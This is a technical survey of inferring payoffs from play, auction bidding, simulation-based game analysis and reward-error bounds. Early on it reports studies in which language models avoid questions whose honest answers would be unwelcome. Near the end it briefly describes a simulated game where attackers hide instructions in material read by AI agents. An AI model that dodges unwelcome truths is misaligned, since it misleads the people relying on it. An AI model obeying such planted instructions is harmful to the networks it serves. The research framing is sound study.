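A fitted utility function that predicts held-out choices is a good summary of choices made under the same conditions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The held-out questions had the same form as the questions used for fitting, so this accuracy is not evidence that the utilities predict other kinds of behaviour.

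Predictions in new conditions need to be tested separately. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases. This is useful evidence that the utilities carry over from one kind of question to another, but the model only had to give an answer rather than act on it.

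Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same utilities act as incentives. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked high won 51.2% of the time against entries written for one it had ranked low, which is no better than chance.

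The models were able to do better, since entries written under an instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to the promised outcome in some cases. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The choice of task matters. *do llms have desires*, a post about the same experiments, reports that the effort instruction made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. Their experiment does not show whether a model would act on these utilities if it had to choose between actions instead of deciding how well to write.

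A claim about a model's goals needs tests like the wall in CoinRun, where the possible goals lead to different actions. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on a chess-style Elo scale, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This avoidance could come from a goal of pleasing people or from a habit that training happened to strengthen. In either case, a firm that lets a model choose which customers to answer first should check for it.

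## Inferring other players' payoffs from how they play

*Inverse game theory* is the search for payoffs that would make observed play rational. A firm might use it to estimate a competitor's costs from its prices, and an auctioneer might use it to estimate the most that bidders would pay. Analysts usually assume that the observed play is a Nash equilibrium.

### Feasible payoffs in a 2×2 game

For the two friends who choose between concerts, only two differences in the row player's payoffs affect the row player's choice. Let x be the gain from choosing Bach over Stravinsky when the column player is at Bach, and y the gain from choosing Stravinsky over Bach when the column player is at Stravinsky. In the original table, x = 3 and y = 2. If the column player attends Bach with probability q, Bach is better for the row player by

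q·x − (1 − q)·y.

In equilibrium, this amount must be at least zero if the row player always goes to Bach, at most zero if the row player always goes to Stravinsky, and exactly zero if the row player sometimes goes to each. The column player's payoffs must meet the same kind of condition. These conditions define the feasible payoff set.

If both friends always go to Bach, then q = 1 and the condition is x ≥ 0. The observer learns nothing about y, because the column player never goes to Stravinsky. A defender in a security game can avoid this problem by varying the patrols and watching how attackers respond, but an outside observer can't influence the play.

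If the friends play the mixed equilibrium, q = 2/5 and the condition becomes 2x = 3y. The true values of 3 and 2 satisfy it, as do 30 and 20. So do −3 and −2, which describe someone who wants to avoid the other friend. Mixed play therefore reveals the ratio of x to y but not their sign. The table of zeros also satisfies the condition, as always.

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the whole set of feasible payoffs and choosing from it once the purpose is clear. Suppose the observer of the mixed equilibrium wants to predict what the row player will do if the column player starts going to Bach half the time. With x = 3 and y = 2, the row player will go to Bach. With x = −3 and y = −2, the row player will go to Stravinsky. If the observer also knows that the friends enjoy each other's company, only positive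 values remain, and with any of them the row player will go to Bach. The scale of the payoffs is still unknown, but the row player's choice doesn't depend on it.

### Payoffs built from features

Larger games need stronger assumptions. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) studied a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home. The game has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible outcomes, so a full table of every driver's payoffs would have more than 114,000 entries. They instead described each trip by its time, distance, fuel use and time spent standing still, and assumed that a driver's payoff is a weighted sum of these features, which leaves the observer only four weights to find.

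Many choices of weights can still fit the same behaviour, including setting all four to zero. Waugh and colleagues therefore chose a prediction of behaviour before choosing any weights. Whatever the true weights are, drivers must have no more to gain from changing routes under the predicted behaviour than under the observed behaviour. Many predictions usually pass this test, and the method picks the most random one, called the *maximum entropy* prediction, which has the smallest worst-case error among them. The calculation also gives each constraint a number, its Lagrange multiplier, and the observer can combine these numbers into an estimate of the payoff weights.

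In the simulation, the drivers cared mostly about time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observed outcomes, while counting how often each outcome occurred needed about 10,000 observations to do better. Counting also can't predict behaviour in a changed game. When Waugh and colleagues added a road, their method had a prediction error of 3.09 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model. Predicting from the true behaviour would have given an error of about 2.7, and random guessing about 6.8. The method also beat the logistic model after they added a driver, made fuel more important or put roadworks on the main road.

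These results show how much a correct list of features can help, because the simulated drivers' payoffs were a weighted sum of features on the list. With real drivers, the estimated weights would also reflect the effects of anything left off the list, such as the bridge closures mentioned earlier.

### Payoff differences from choice frequencies

Under quantal response, the row player's choice frequencies at the concerts satisfy

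log(P(Bach) / P(Stravinsky)) = λ × (q·x − (1 − q)·y).

The left side and q come from the data, so if λ is known, the equation is linear in the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to zero-sum games. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the frequencies give m + n − 2 equations. A 10×10 table has 100 entries but provides only 18 equations, so the observer again needs features. The payoffs have a unique solution if there are as many independent equations as unknown weights. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

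An example from Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows the calculation. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Both get 3 if they both hunt stag, both get 1 if they both hunt hare, and otherwise they get nothing. The first hunter has λ = 0.5 and chooses stag 78% of the time, while the second has λ = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. The observer knows both values of λ and knows that the game is symmetric. Let x now be the gain from choosing stag when the other hunter does, and y the gain from choosing hare when the other hunter does. Then

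0.89x − 0.11y = log(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09.

The solution is x = 2.97 and y = 1.03, close to the true values of 3 and 1. But y is very sensitive to the data. If the observer had recorded 79% instead of 78%, the solution would have been x = 3.26 and y = 2.33. The hunters seldom face partners who hunt hare, so their choices contain little information about what hare is worth in that case.

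### An unknown λ

The frequencies determine only the product of λ and the payoffs, so an observer who assumes twice the true λ will infer payoffs half their true size. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) measured this effect in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* by simulating 10×10 zero-sum games with five payoff weights and 10,000 observations. The true λ was 0.5, and the squares of the weights added up to 1.

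| Assumed λ | Effect on the inferred weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | Correct scale | 0.14 |
| 1 | Half the correct size | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | Twice the correct size | 1.04 |
| Estimated together with the weights | Correct scale | 0.12 |

The joint method estimates λ times the weights, then rescales the result to the known length of 1. It slightly outperforms the method that is given λ because using the known length removes errors in scale. However, it requires an assumption about the weights' length instead of one about λ. If the assumed length is five times too small, the inferred weights will be five times too small and λ five times too large, but the ratios between the weights will still be right.

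Those ratios are enough to predict play if the game changes only in ways the weights already cover, but not if someone adds a payoff in known units. Suppose a driver with λ = 0.5 gets 2 more from the motorway than from the side road, and so takes the motorway 73% of the time. An observer who assumes λ = 1 infers a difference of 1 and predicts the same 73%. If the city then introduces a motorway toll worth 1.5, the driver will use the motorway 56% of the time, but the observer will predict 38%.

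Estimating λ can also make the estimated payoffs less stable. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) jointly fitted λ and the payoffs to simulated games between two drivers who each choose to go or wait. With 500 observations, the average error in the payoff weights was 0.155. With 1,000, the fitted λ rose from 0.5 to 2 and the error rose to 0.433. With 2,000, λ fell again and the error was 0.131. They attribute the jump to the model being more sensitive to sampling noise when λ is high. The data also came from coordinated play that doesn't follow the quantal response model, so the fitted values had to compensate for a wrong assumption. In a traffic simulation without coordination, estimating λ reproduced the frequencies of the drivers' actions better than fixing it at 1, but both versions predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly.

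### How much play an observer needs

Barbara and colleagues asked how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible set without assuming quantal response. Two players, each with n actions, repeatedly play the same equilibrium, and the observer sees only their actions. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the estimated set is within ε of some truly feasible table in every entry, and vice versa. The observer accepts a probability δ that the estimate is less accurate than this.

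For exact equilibria, no finite number of observations is enough in general. Their two-action example can be applied to the concerts. Suppose the column player always goes to Bach. If the row player always does the same, every table with x ≥ 0 is feasible. But if the row player goes to Stravinsky once in a thousand evenings, an exact equilibrium requires the two concerts to be equally good for the row player, so x = 0. A table that gives the row player 1 for Bach and −1 for Stravinsky is feasible in the first case but one unit away from every feasible table in the second.

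An observer who watches 1,000 evenings has a 37% chance of never seeing the row player at Stravinsky, and so of confusing the two cases. Watching longer helps with this player, but another player might go to Stravinsky once in a million evenings. However long the observer plans to watch, some equilibrium contains an action too rare to show up.

The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability. The observer first needs enough data to see all of these actions. If the rarest has a probability of 1%, about 300 observations give a 95% chance of seeing it. After that, the main cost is measuring the frequencies accurately, which takes a number of observations of order

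(n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of observations needed, while doubling the number of actions at most doubles it. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can reduce this number by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A simple procedure achieves this rate by counting how often each action occurs and keeping every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

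Real players are rarely in exact equilibrium. If each player's payoff may be up to α below that of the best response, the jump disappears. With α = 0.01, visiting Stravinsky once in a thousand evenings lowers the row player's average payoff by x/1,000, which is within α for any x up to 10. Since x cannot exceed 2, those rare visits no longer rule out a strong preference for Bach.

However, the required number of observations is now of order (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) when ε is small, so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by ten. The difficulty comes from actions with probabilities close to α. If the row player goes to Stravinsky 0.5% of the time, α = 0.01 allows any x up to 2, but at 0.6% it allows x only up to 1.67, so the observer has to tell these two frequencies apart. A larger α makes this easier but also lets more payoff tables into the set.

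Choosing α in advance can be difficult when play is noisy. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, instead look for the payoffs under which the players had the least to gain, in total, from deviating. If all payoffs were zero, no player could gain by deviating, so they rule out this solution by requiring the payoff weights to add up to 1. They tested the method on a simulated market in which 20 firms decide how much to sell in seven places. Their method stayed accurate under noise, whereas an established method based on the firms' marginal profits produced degenerate estimates. They caution that even perfect predictions do not guarantee that the inferred weights are correct.

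### Bidders' values in auctions

Auctions are the main economic application, and they avoid much of the ambiguity. A bidder who loses gets nothing, and a bidder who wins gets the value of the object minus the price. Measuring these payoffs in money fixes both the zero and the unit, so the analyst has only one unknown per bidder, the value of the object to that bidder.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. Bidders offer less than the object is worth to them, because winning at its full value would gain them nothing. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, trace the estimation of values in these auctions to a 2000 paper by Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong. The method uses the distribution of bids to estimate the competition each bidder faced, then finds the value that would make the observed bid the best response.

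Suppose there are two bidders and bids are spread evenly between €0 and €50. A bid of €30 wins 60% of the time. Raising it by €1 costs about €0.60 on average, because the bidder pays €1 more in the 60% of cases that were already wins. It also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of winning, and each extra win is worth v − 30, where v is the bidder's value. At the best bid the two effects balance, so 0.02 × (v − 30) = 0.60 and v = €60. With k bidders whose values are independent, the general formula is

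v = b + G(b) / ((k − 1)·g(b)),

where G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is the density of bids around b. Analysts can estimate both from past auctions.

The inferred value depends on the assumptions about the bidders. With three bidders instead of two, the same €30 bid implies a value of €45. It also implies €45 with two risk-averse bidders whose utility is the square root of their profit, because such bidders shade their bids less. Data problems can also change the inferred value, which rises from €60 to €67.50 if the analyst underestimates the density of bids near €30 by a fifth.

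The formula also requires every bidder to have worked out the best response to the others. Haile and Tamer (2003) relied on two weaker assumptions, that people don't bid more than their value and don't let a rival win at a price they were willing to beat. If someone stops at €50 and loses to a bid of €80, their value is between €50 and roughly €80. Nekipelov and colleagues point out that such ranges are often very wide.

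Another approach is designed for online advertising, where advertisers bid for clicks in a stream of auctions and keep adjusting their bids. The analyst assumes only that an advertiser learns well enough to have low regret, meaning that the best fixed bid would have earned it little more than its actual bids did. For example, suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for €100. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for €150, and a lower one 80 clicks for €70. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at no more than €2.50, because otherwise the 20 extra clicks would have been worth more than the extra €50. It must also value a click at no less than €1.50, or it would have done better to give up 20 clicks and save €30. If the analyst allows a total regret of €10, the range widens to between €1 and €3.

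Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires surprisingly little extra data. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated range shrinks at a rate of about (log N / N)^(1/3) under mild conditions, compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium. However, the method gives a range of values instead of a single number, and the analyst must decide how much regret to allow.

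Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's advertising auctions. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below the estimated value of a click. Some of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret, as expected in equilibrium, but most had considerably more. Nekipelov and colleagues think the advertisers were still learning to bid on these. The method assumes that the value of a click stays fixed, so a change in value during the period could also look like regret.

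### Equilibria computed from inferred payoffs

Estimated payoffs are often used in further calculations. A designer might infer the payoffs of expert players, compute an equilibrium from those payoffs and program robots to play it. Barbara and colleagues, citing Freihaut and Ramponi, warn that the computed strategies can do arbitrarily badly in the real game.

Suppose the two hunters always hunt stag together. The observer can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. One of the feasible tables that Freihaut and Ramponi give is this:

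| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this table, one hunter choosing stag and the other hare is an equilibrium. The hare hunter gets 2 and would get no more by switching, while the stag hunter gets −1 and would get −10 by switching. But if two robots play this way in the real game, both get nothing, and the one hunting hare could gain 3 by switching. If each hunter instead lost 1,000 from a mismatch in the real game, the experts would still hunt stag together and the same table would still be feasible, but the robot hunting hare could gain 1,003 by switching.

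Freihaut and Ramponi measure this failure by the *Nash imitation gap*, the most that any player could gain in the real game by deviating from the computed strategies. A gap of zero means the strategies are an equilibrium of the real game, though not necessarily a good one. Even with the correct payoffs, a program might choose the equilibrium in which both robots hunt hare. The gap would be zero, but each would get 1 instead of 3. This can't happen to a single decision-maker, whose optimal policies all have the same value.

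One remedy is to accept only payoffs that are consistent with every equilibrium of the real game, but observers usually see just one equilibrium, and computing the others may be impractical. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use quantal response to ensure a single equilibrium. In their example, quantal response rules out the misleading table, in which x = 0 and y = −9, because only values close to 3 and 1 fit the observed frequencies.

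Zero-sum games always have a single quantal response equilibrium, but other games may have several unless the players are noisy enough. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the stag hunt has only one. If both hunters have λ = 5, it has one in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they choose hare more than 99% of the time. Even a designer who has recovered the payoffs exactly must then make sure the robots coordinate on stag.

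## Estimating a payoff matrix by simulation

Inferring payoffs from play requires players to watch. An analyst who has a program that can act out the situation can instead measure the payoffs by running it. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* does this for situations that are too complicated to write down as a table, such as a series of auctions or an attack on a computer network. Wellman and colleagues describe a procedure with six steps:

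1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Run the simulator many times for each combination of strategies.
3. Average each player's payoffs over the runs to fill one cell of an estimated payoff matrix.
4. Find an equilibrium of the estimated game.
5. Look for a strategy that would earn some player more against that equilibrium.
6. Add any such strategy and return to step 2, or stop if the possible gain is small enough.

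In the main example of Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete in three successive auctions. Each bidder always bids a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the next item would add to the value of the items already won. The bidders are interchangeable, so only 10 of the 27 combinations are distinct, and Wellman and colleagues simulated each one 10,000 times. If all three bidders play 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.3 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. All three playing 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one in this table.

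### From payoff errors to regret

Suppose the estimated game has a uniform error of ε, so that every estimated payoff û is within ε of the true payoff u. Let x be a player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game and s any alternative, while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies. Then

u(s) ≤ û(s) + ε ≤ û(x) + ε ≤ u(x) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, which also applies to mixed strategies because their payoffs are weighted averages of cells. The middle step holds because x is a best response in the estimated game. Therefore no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, so the equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true one. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof. The factor of 2 arises because the two errors can have opposite signs.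 If a low bid really earns 10 and a high bid 10.2, an ε of 0.1 allows both estimates to be 10.1. The low bid then looks like a best response, although it earns 0.2 less than the high bid.

An analyst may want to know all the equilibria instead of just one. Write E_r(G) for the set of strategy combinations in which no player can gain more than r by deviating in game G. If G is the true game and Ĝ the estimated one, then

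E₀(G) ⊆ E_2ε(Ĝ) ⊆ E_4ε(G).

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* by applying the same argument in both directions. With ε = 0.05, an analyst who lists every strategy profile with an estimated regret of up to 0.1 will include every true equilibrium, and nothing on the list will have a true regret above 0.2. The guarantee covers only regret, because a small change in payoffs can change the equilibrium strategies sharply.

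Some entries on such a list will be *spurious equilibria*, which pass the test in the estimated game but are not equilibria of the true game. Wellman and colleagues counted them in 100 random auction games, each with three bidders, four items and 27 combinations of strategies. They estimated each game from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per combination, with a tolerance for regret that depended on the number of runs. At 100 runs, many combinations passed the test but were not equilibria according to a reference estimate from 10,000 runs, and larger samples steadily eliminated these.

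### How many runs each cell needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m independent runs misses the true mean by more than ε. The chance is at most 2·exp(−2mε²/c²), where c is the distance between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. If the game has |Γ| payoffs to estimate, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most |Γ| times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

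m ≥ c² ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2ε²).

If two players have three strategies each, there are nine combinations with two payoffs each, so |Γ| = 18. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the logarithm is 6.58 and the analyst needs about 1,316 runs per combination, or 11,844 in total. There is then at least a 95% chance that the computed equilibrium has a regret of at most 0.1.

A single payoff would need 738 runs, so making all 18 accurate at once less than doubles the number of runs per combination. A larger game needs more runs mainly because it has more combinations of strategies. With 100 strategies per player, each combination needs 2,719 runs, and the 10,000 combinations together need more than 27 million. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs.

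Published studies have often used far fewer games. Tuyls and colleagues applied the bound to three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The three pairs of versions had played 63, 65 and 133 games. One version was the equilibrium choice in the estimated game, but the bound guaranteed only, with 78% confidence, that switching from it to another version would raise the chance of winning by at most 30 percentage points.

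They also examined a payoff table for Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Payoffs ranged from −13 to 13, and each cell was estimated from 100 runs. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence would have required about 886,000 runs per cell. With 100 runs, Hoeffding's formula gives an error bound ε of about 4.7. The first player's two best strategies against the opponent's equilibrium strategy differed by only 0.45, so the bound was too loose to establish which was better.

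### Getting more from each run

Hoeffding's formula uses only the range of the payoffs, so it has to allow for payoffs that jump between the extremes from run to run. Bennett's inequality also uses v, the largest variance of any payoff in the game, and leads to

m ≥ 2 ln(2|Γ|/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

In the example with 18 payoffs, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives v = 0.01, and 141 runs per combination are enough, compared with 1,316 under Hoeffding's bound. With the largest possible variance, 0.25, the number is 1,404, slightly more than under Hoeffding's. Analysts rarely know v in advance, but they can estimate it from the same runs and add a safety margin.

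Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, bound the error in each payoff estimate using that payoff's own variance. Their program stops simulating a combination of strategies once its payoffs are accurate enough and spends the remaining runs on noisier combinations. The number of runs saved depends heavily on how the variance is distributed across combinations. Cousins and colleagues also distinguish the computation needed to run a simulator from the data that must be collected for it. If market research on bidders' values is the expensive part, the analyst can test every combination on the same set of values.

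Correcting for luck also reduces the number of runs needed. A *control variate* is a quantity that affects the payoff and has a known average. Suppose a manufacturer's strategy earned an average profit of 30 in runs where demand averaged 110, but the long-run average demand is 100. If profit rises by 0.5 for each unit of demand, the corrected estimate is 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 25. Wellman and colleagues describe a study of a simulated computer market in which each run took seven hours of processor time. Correcting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

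Using the order of events in a game can also make payoff estimates more accurate. In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022) record what happened during each run as well as the final payoffs. If two of a firm's strategies differ only in what it does when demand is low, a high-demand run of either strategy is evidence about both. With a plain payoff matrix, that run would be used only for the strategy the firm played. Konicki and colleagues found that using even a little of this structure greatly reduced the error in the estimated payoffs for the same amount of simulation.

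### Bootstrapped regret

The bounds have to hold for the worst case, so they can be much larger than the actual error. Wellman and colleagues show this with an auction game small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two items, and each can play 0.3 or 0.7. With 20 runs per cell, a bound based on the known variance allowed an error of about 5.63 in each payoff, and so a regret of up to 11.26. The equilibrium of the estimated game, in which each bidder plays 0.3 with probability 0.35, had a regret of 0.01 in the true game.

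An analyst who doesn't know the true game can use the *bootstrap*, which treats the recorded runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have occurred. For each cell, the computer draws 20 payoffs from the 20 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. The analyst then calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in the resulting payoff matrix, which differs slightly from the original. Wellman and colleagues did this 50 times and found a mean regret of 0.24, a median of 0.16 and a 95% level of 0.72. The sample had been a lucky one, but the bootstrap estimates were still far closer to the true regret than the bound was. They report that earlier tests often found that bootstrapped regret was well calibrated.

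The bootstrap has no guarantee, however, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be far too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. Suppose a strategy leads to bankruptcy in 1% of runs. A sample of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing no bankruptcy, in which case resampling can't produce one. A bound that uses the full range of possible payoffs still allows for bankruptcy.

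### Training new strategies

The procedure needs a source of new strategies, and people who write them by hand may overlook good ones. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, generates strategies by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the payoffs for all combinations of the strategies found so far.
2. Solve this small game for a mixture of strategies for each player.
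3. Train a new policy for each player that earns as much as possible against the other players' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies and start again.

If the mixtures in the second step form a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is a version of the 2003 *double oracle* method. The equilibrium may contain only a few strategies, and a policy trained against those may do badly against the others. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also tried mixtures in which every earlier strategy keeps some minimum probability. According to Wellman and colleagues, nobody yet knows which mixture is best for a given game.

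Adding strategies does not always bring the analyst closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, two players each have four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1 or 4, 6 against strategy 2, and 8 against strategy 3. An analyst who starts with only strategy 1 finds an equilibrium in which each player earns 1, but a player could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. After the analyst adds strategy 2, both players choose it and the regret is 6 − 2 = 4. Adding strategy 3 raises the regret to 8 − 3 = 5, and only adding strategy 4 reduces it to zero. In this game, computing a best response to strategy 1 would have found strategy 4 immediately, but this shortcut is not guaranteed to work in general.

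### Strategies written by a language model

Reinforcement learning can take millions of simulated games and produces neural networks that people can't easily inspect. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a language model that writes each new strategy as a computer program. The model receives the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they play. In the strongest version for poker, a search program tests many candidates against the current mixture of opponent strategies and prompts the model to modify the ones that score well.

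After 20 rounds, they tested the results in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against an equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever possible. The strongest version won 49.3 per match on average and lost 4.4 to the equilibrium player, its toughest opponent. PSRO with reinforcement learning won 13.3 on average and lost 58.4 to its toughest opponent. A reader can see in the code that one of the best programs estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to decide when to bluff.

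Information about the opponents made a large difference. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a model that wrote its strategies in one attempt lost by 67 points to the opponent it did worst against when it had descriptions of the current strategies, and by 614 when it had none. Hennes and colleagues measured weaknesses only against fixed sets of opponents, so a new opponent designed to beat the poker program might win far more than 4.4 per match.

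### Simulating only the cells that matter

PSRO adds a row and a column to the matrix in every round, so simulation soon takes up most of its computation. Most cells don't affect the regret of a particular equilibrium. If two players have 100 strategies each and the equilibrium uses one strategy per player, its regret depends on 199 of the 10,000 cells: the equilibrium cell and 99 deviations for each player.

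Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, tighten the 2ε bound by weighting each payoff error by the probability that the opponent plays the corresponding strategy. Errors in payoffs against strategies the opponent never plays therefore don't affect the bound. The tightest version counts only errors that underrate a deviation or overrate the equilibrium strategy, because only these cause regret. In 240 test runs, this version averaged a quarter of the standard bound.

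Calculating that bound requires the true payoffs, so Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate for practical use. It assigns the highest possible payoff to every unsimulated deviation. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the opponent always plays the same strategy, the equilibrium has a payoff of 0.6 and the best simulated deviation has a payoff of 0.62. If one deviation hasn't been simulated, the certificate's upper bound on regret is 0.4. If a simulation then estimates that deviation's payoff at 0.5, the upper bound falls to 0.02, plus a margin for sampling noise.

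To solve the game, the analyst still needs payoffs for the cells that were not simulated. Wellman and colleagues use the three-bidder auction to illustrate how these can be predicted. Averaging the results for 0.3 and 0.5 suggests that a bidder who plays 0.4 against two bidders who play 0.3 will earn 47.85, while simulation gives 50.48. Playing 0.3 earns 51.5, so it is the better choice under either figure, but its advantage is 1.02 in simulation instead of the predicted 3.65.

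Lanier and colleagues train a model on the payoffs already measured and use it to predict the rest. They then simulate cells that the estimated equilibrium depends on and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain, along with a few random cells in case some predictions with low uncertainty are wrong. They tested this in PSRO, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 5% of the matrix in each of twelve rounds. In a game whose equilibrium used two strategies per player, the final regret was 0.024, against 0.036 for simulating every cell, which took three times as much simulation. That difference could be due to chance. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers among battlefields, simulating every cell was better, with a regret of 0.045 against 0.082. The equilibrium there used 12 of the 21 strategies on each side, so 360 of the 441 cells mattered.

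### What more runs cannot repair

More runs bring the estimates closer to the simulator's own averages, which may be wrong. An auction simulator, for example, might draw the bidders' values from last year's market. If each average is up to b away from the real payoff, the uniform error can be as large as ε + b and the regret as large as 2(ε + b). With b = 0.1, even unlimited runs guarantee only that the regret is at most 0.2.

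This problem is hard to check when the simulated agents are language models. Lanier and colleagues built a network game in which an attacker hides instructions in material that such agents read, and a defender audits, resets or isolates the agents. Their method needed one new cell to reach a level of regret that random selection reached with four. They measured regret within the simulator, so the result does not test whether agents in a real network would behave the same way. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) points out that researchers can't derive the behaviour of language-model agents analytically and have to measure it over repeated runs, with the settings fixed and recorded. Changing the model or the wording of its prompt may change the payoffs, and then the old runs no longer apply.

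Missing strategies are a separate problem, because the 2ε guarantee covers only deviations to strategies in the matrix. The lowest bid in the three-bidder auction was 30% of an item's added value, so the matrix cannot show whether a bid of 20% would earn more. Training a best response is a useful check, but failing to find a better strategy doesn't prove that none exists. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full one, so confidence in the results must come mostly from experiments.

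Even a complete and accurate matrix may lead to wrong predictions about players who don't know their own payoffs. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies players who estimate payoffs from a small sample of their opponents' actions and then choose by quantal response. Such players favor actions whose estimated payoffs vary more. Suppose three actions are equally good, and a player with λ = 1 values two of them correctly but is equally likely to overrate or underrate the third by 1. The player picks the third action 58% of the time when overrating it and 16% when underrating it, which averages to 37%, compared with one third if the estimates were correct.

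## How payoff errors affect a single decision-maker

If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, a decision-maker making a single choice loses at most 2ε compared with the best option, by the same argument as for a simulated game. A reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of choices, so its losses can add up.

### Reward errors over many steps

Suppose every estimated reward is within ε of the true one. With discounting, the estimated value of any policy is then within

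ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

of its true value. As in a single choice, the regret is at most twice the error, 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2.

A loss this large can happen. Suppose a machine can run forever in either of two modes, which truly earn 0.50 and 0.52 per step, and the agent estimates both at 0.51. If the agent picks the worse mode, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total after discounting. But the better mode is worth 52 in total, so the loss is only about 4%.

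The bound is often much looser than this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* η(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, so an error in a reward affects the policy's value only in proportion to how often the policy collects that reward. The loss reaches the bound only if, at every step, the agent overrates its chosen policy by ε and underrates the best policy by ε. Positive and negative errors along a route partly cancel.

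Errors also have less time to accumulate in short tasks. If every policy finishes within 10 steps, the bound falls from 2 to 0.19. Potential-based shaping is an extreme case of errors cancelling out. In Klassen's bicycle problem, shaping changes some rewards by about 3. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then about 600, but riding forward is still the best policy.

### Errors in estimated values

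An agent can have the correct reward function and still misjudge the value of the states its actions lead to. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 that if every estimated value is within ε of the optimal value, an agent that always picks the action that looks best loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ).

At each step, the agent compares actions by their immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. By the one-step argument, its choice is at most 2γε worse than the best one. It can lose this much at every step, and the discounted losses add up to the bound.

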